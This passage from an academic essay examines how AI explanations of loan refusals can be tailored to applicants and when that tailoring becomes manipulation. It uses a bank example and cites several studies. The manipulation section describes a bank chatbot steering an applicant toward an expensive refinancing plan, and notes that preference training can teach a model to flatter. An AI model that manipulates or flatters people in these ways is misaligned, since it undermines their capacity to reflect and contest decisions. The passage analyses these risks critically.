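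A loan officer could use the first move by telling the applicant what the neighbourhood stability score counts. He could then check that they agree by asking her how a street with many students and no burglaries would score. But the applicant can't make the second or fourth move, because she has no control over what the bank counts or how much weight it carries. She could come to understand the score correctly and still object to it.

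Subramonyam and colleagues argue from examples and have not tested the moves. They take the quiz question problem from another team's study and acknowledge that a difference over "important" may not have caused it. Their approach also depends on someone noticing that something is wrong, and the applicant who is thinking of burglaries has no reason to notice. They suggest that future systems could start the repair themselves by stating how they interpret a word and asking whether the person agrees. The applicant would probably benefit from this more than someone who already knows they are confused.

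Buhl, Wrede and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation*, draw on research about tutoring, where a good explainer monitors what the learner has understood and adjusts the help. They report that early explanation systems mostly relied on a fixed description of the user, but newer ones are beginning to adapt during the exchange. The best test of interactive explanation so far is the experiment with the Explanation Navigator, which greatly improved people's ability to recognise what an explanation left open. The Navigator corrected misreadings of charts and figures, so the experiment is weaker evidence about words with two meanings and no evidence about disputed concepts.

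### When tailoring becomes manipulation

An explanation can fit its receiver well and still work against her. The RSA formula would be just as useful to a bank that only wanted fewer complaints. Suppose 40% of applicants accept a refusal quietly after (E), which mentions the neighbourhood score, and 90% do after (F). If the bank uses these figures in place of the chance of understanding, it picks (F) 69% of the time with a weight of 1 and 96% of the time with a weight of 4. Both (E) and (F) are true, but few applicants would learn about the score they had most reason to dispute. Training on preferences carries a similar risk, because a program trained on the choices of people who like flattering explanations will learn to flatter.

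Carli, Najjar and Calvaresi, in *Risk and Exposure of XAI in Persuasion and Argumentation*, distinguish manipulation from persuasion. Persuasion starts from a goal the person has stated, offers arguments and evidence, and leaves her free to disagree. Manipulation, in a definition they take from Cass Sunstein, is influence that does not sufficiently engage her capacity for reflection. They include three situations:

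- the goal is the agreed one, but the explanation is incorrect or biased;
- the explanation is correct, but it serves a different goal from the agreed one;
- both the explanation and the goal are at fault.

A true explanation that serves the wrong goal is particularly hard to detect. Suppose the applicant asks how to get a loan next year, and the bank's chatbot tells her about her card debt because the bank wants to sell her an expensive refinancing plan. The explanation would still pass a test of faithfulness.

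One might reply that every explanation influences people. The bank doesn't tailor (D) to anyone, but (D) is so long that some applicants may get tired and give up. This is a good reason not to treat a standard letter as neutral, but it doesn't excuse a bank that deliberately steers people away from the reasons for its decision.

Carli and colleagues also doubt that designers can tailor explanations to groups, since people of the same age and profession don't all know the same things. Asking each person would be more accurate, but Subramonyam and colleagues warn that a record of someone's goals and priorities can become a detailed profile. They want people to control what a system stores and reuses. A bank that knows more about what will satisfy an applicant can also more easily satisfy her with the wrong explanation.

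Carli and colleagues argue that manipulation can work even when it is disclosed, so rules based on informed consent and transparency are inadequate. They propose assessing systems both before and after deployment. Their account of persuasion also suggests checking whether the person could later reconstruct how she reached her decision and recognise the reasons as her own. The applicant could do this if she paid off her card because a lower balance would have got her the loan, but not if she dropped her complaint because the letter had hidden the neighbourhood score.

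A bank could also separate the content of its letters from their wording. It would first decide which facts every refused applicant must receive, including those she is likely to dispute, and then adapt only the words, order and examples. It could keep the full version available to her and to anyone helping her. It would compare letters by how many correct conclusions people drew from them, rather than by how few people complained. None of this would stop a bank determined to mislead its customers, but it would make the deception easier for an auditor to detect.

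### Which remedy for which failure

| Failure | Remedy | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance | Find out the receiver's question and switch to an explanation that answers it | Indirect: the Explanation Navigator did this, but its test measured which conclusions people drew |
| Unintelligibility from a missing concept | Choose the concepts that real receivers do best with | Teneggi and colleagues' test with 40 people, with mixed results for different birds |
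| Unintelligibility from a word with two meanings | Ask the receiver to restate the explanation, then repair the difference in conversation | Subramonyam and colleagues' examples, without an experiment |
| Too much detail | Show fewer concepts | Ramaswamy and colleagues' test with 125 people, who did as well with 8 concepts as with 32 |
| Questionability | Name the disputed concept accurately and give the receiver a way to contest it | Arguments only |
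| Unsupported inference | Say which conclusion doesn't follow and show an explanation that settles the question | The Explanation Navigator's experiment with 316 people |
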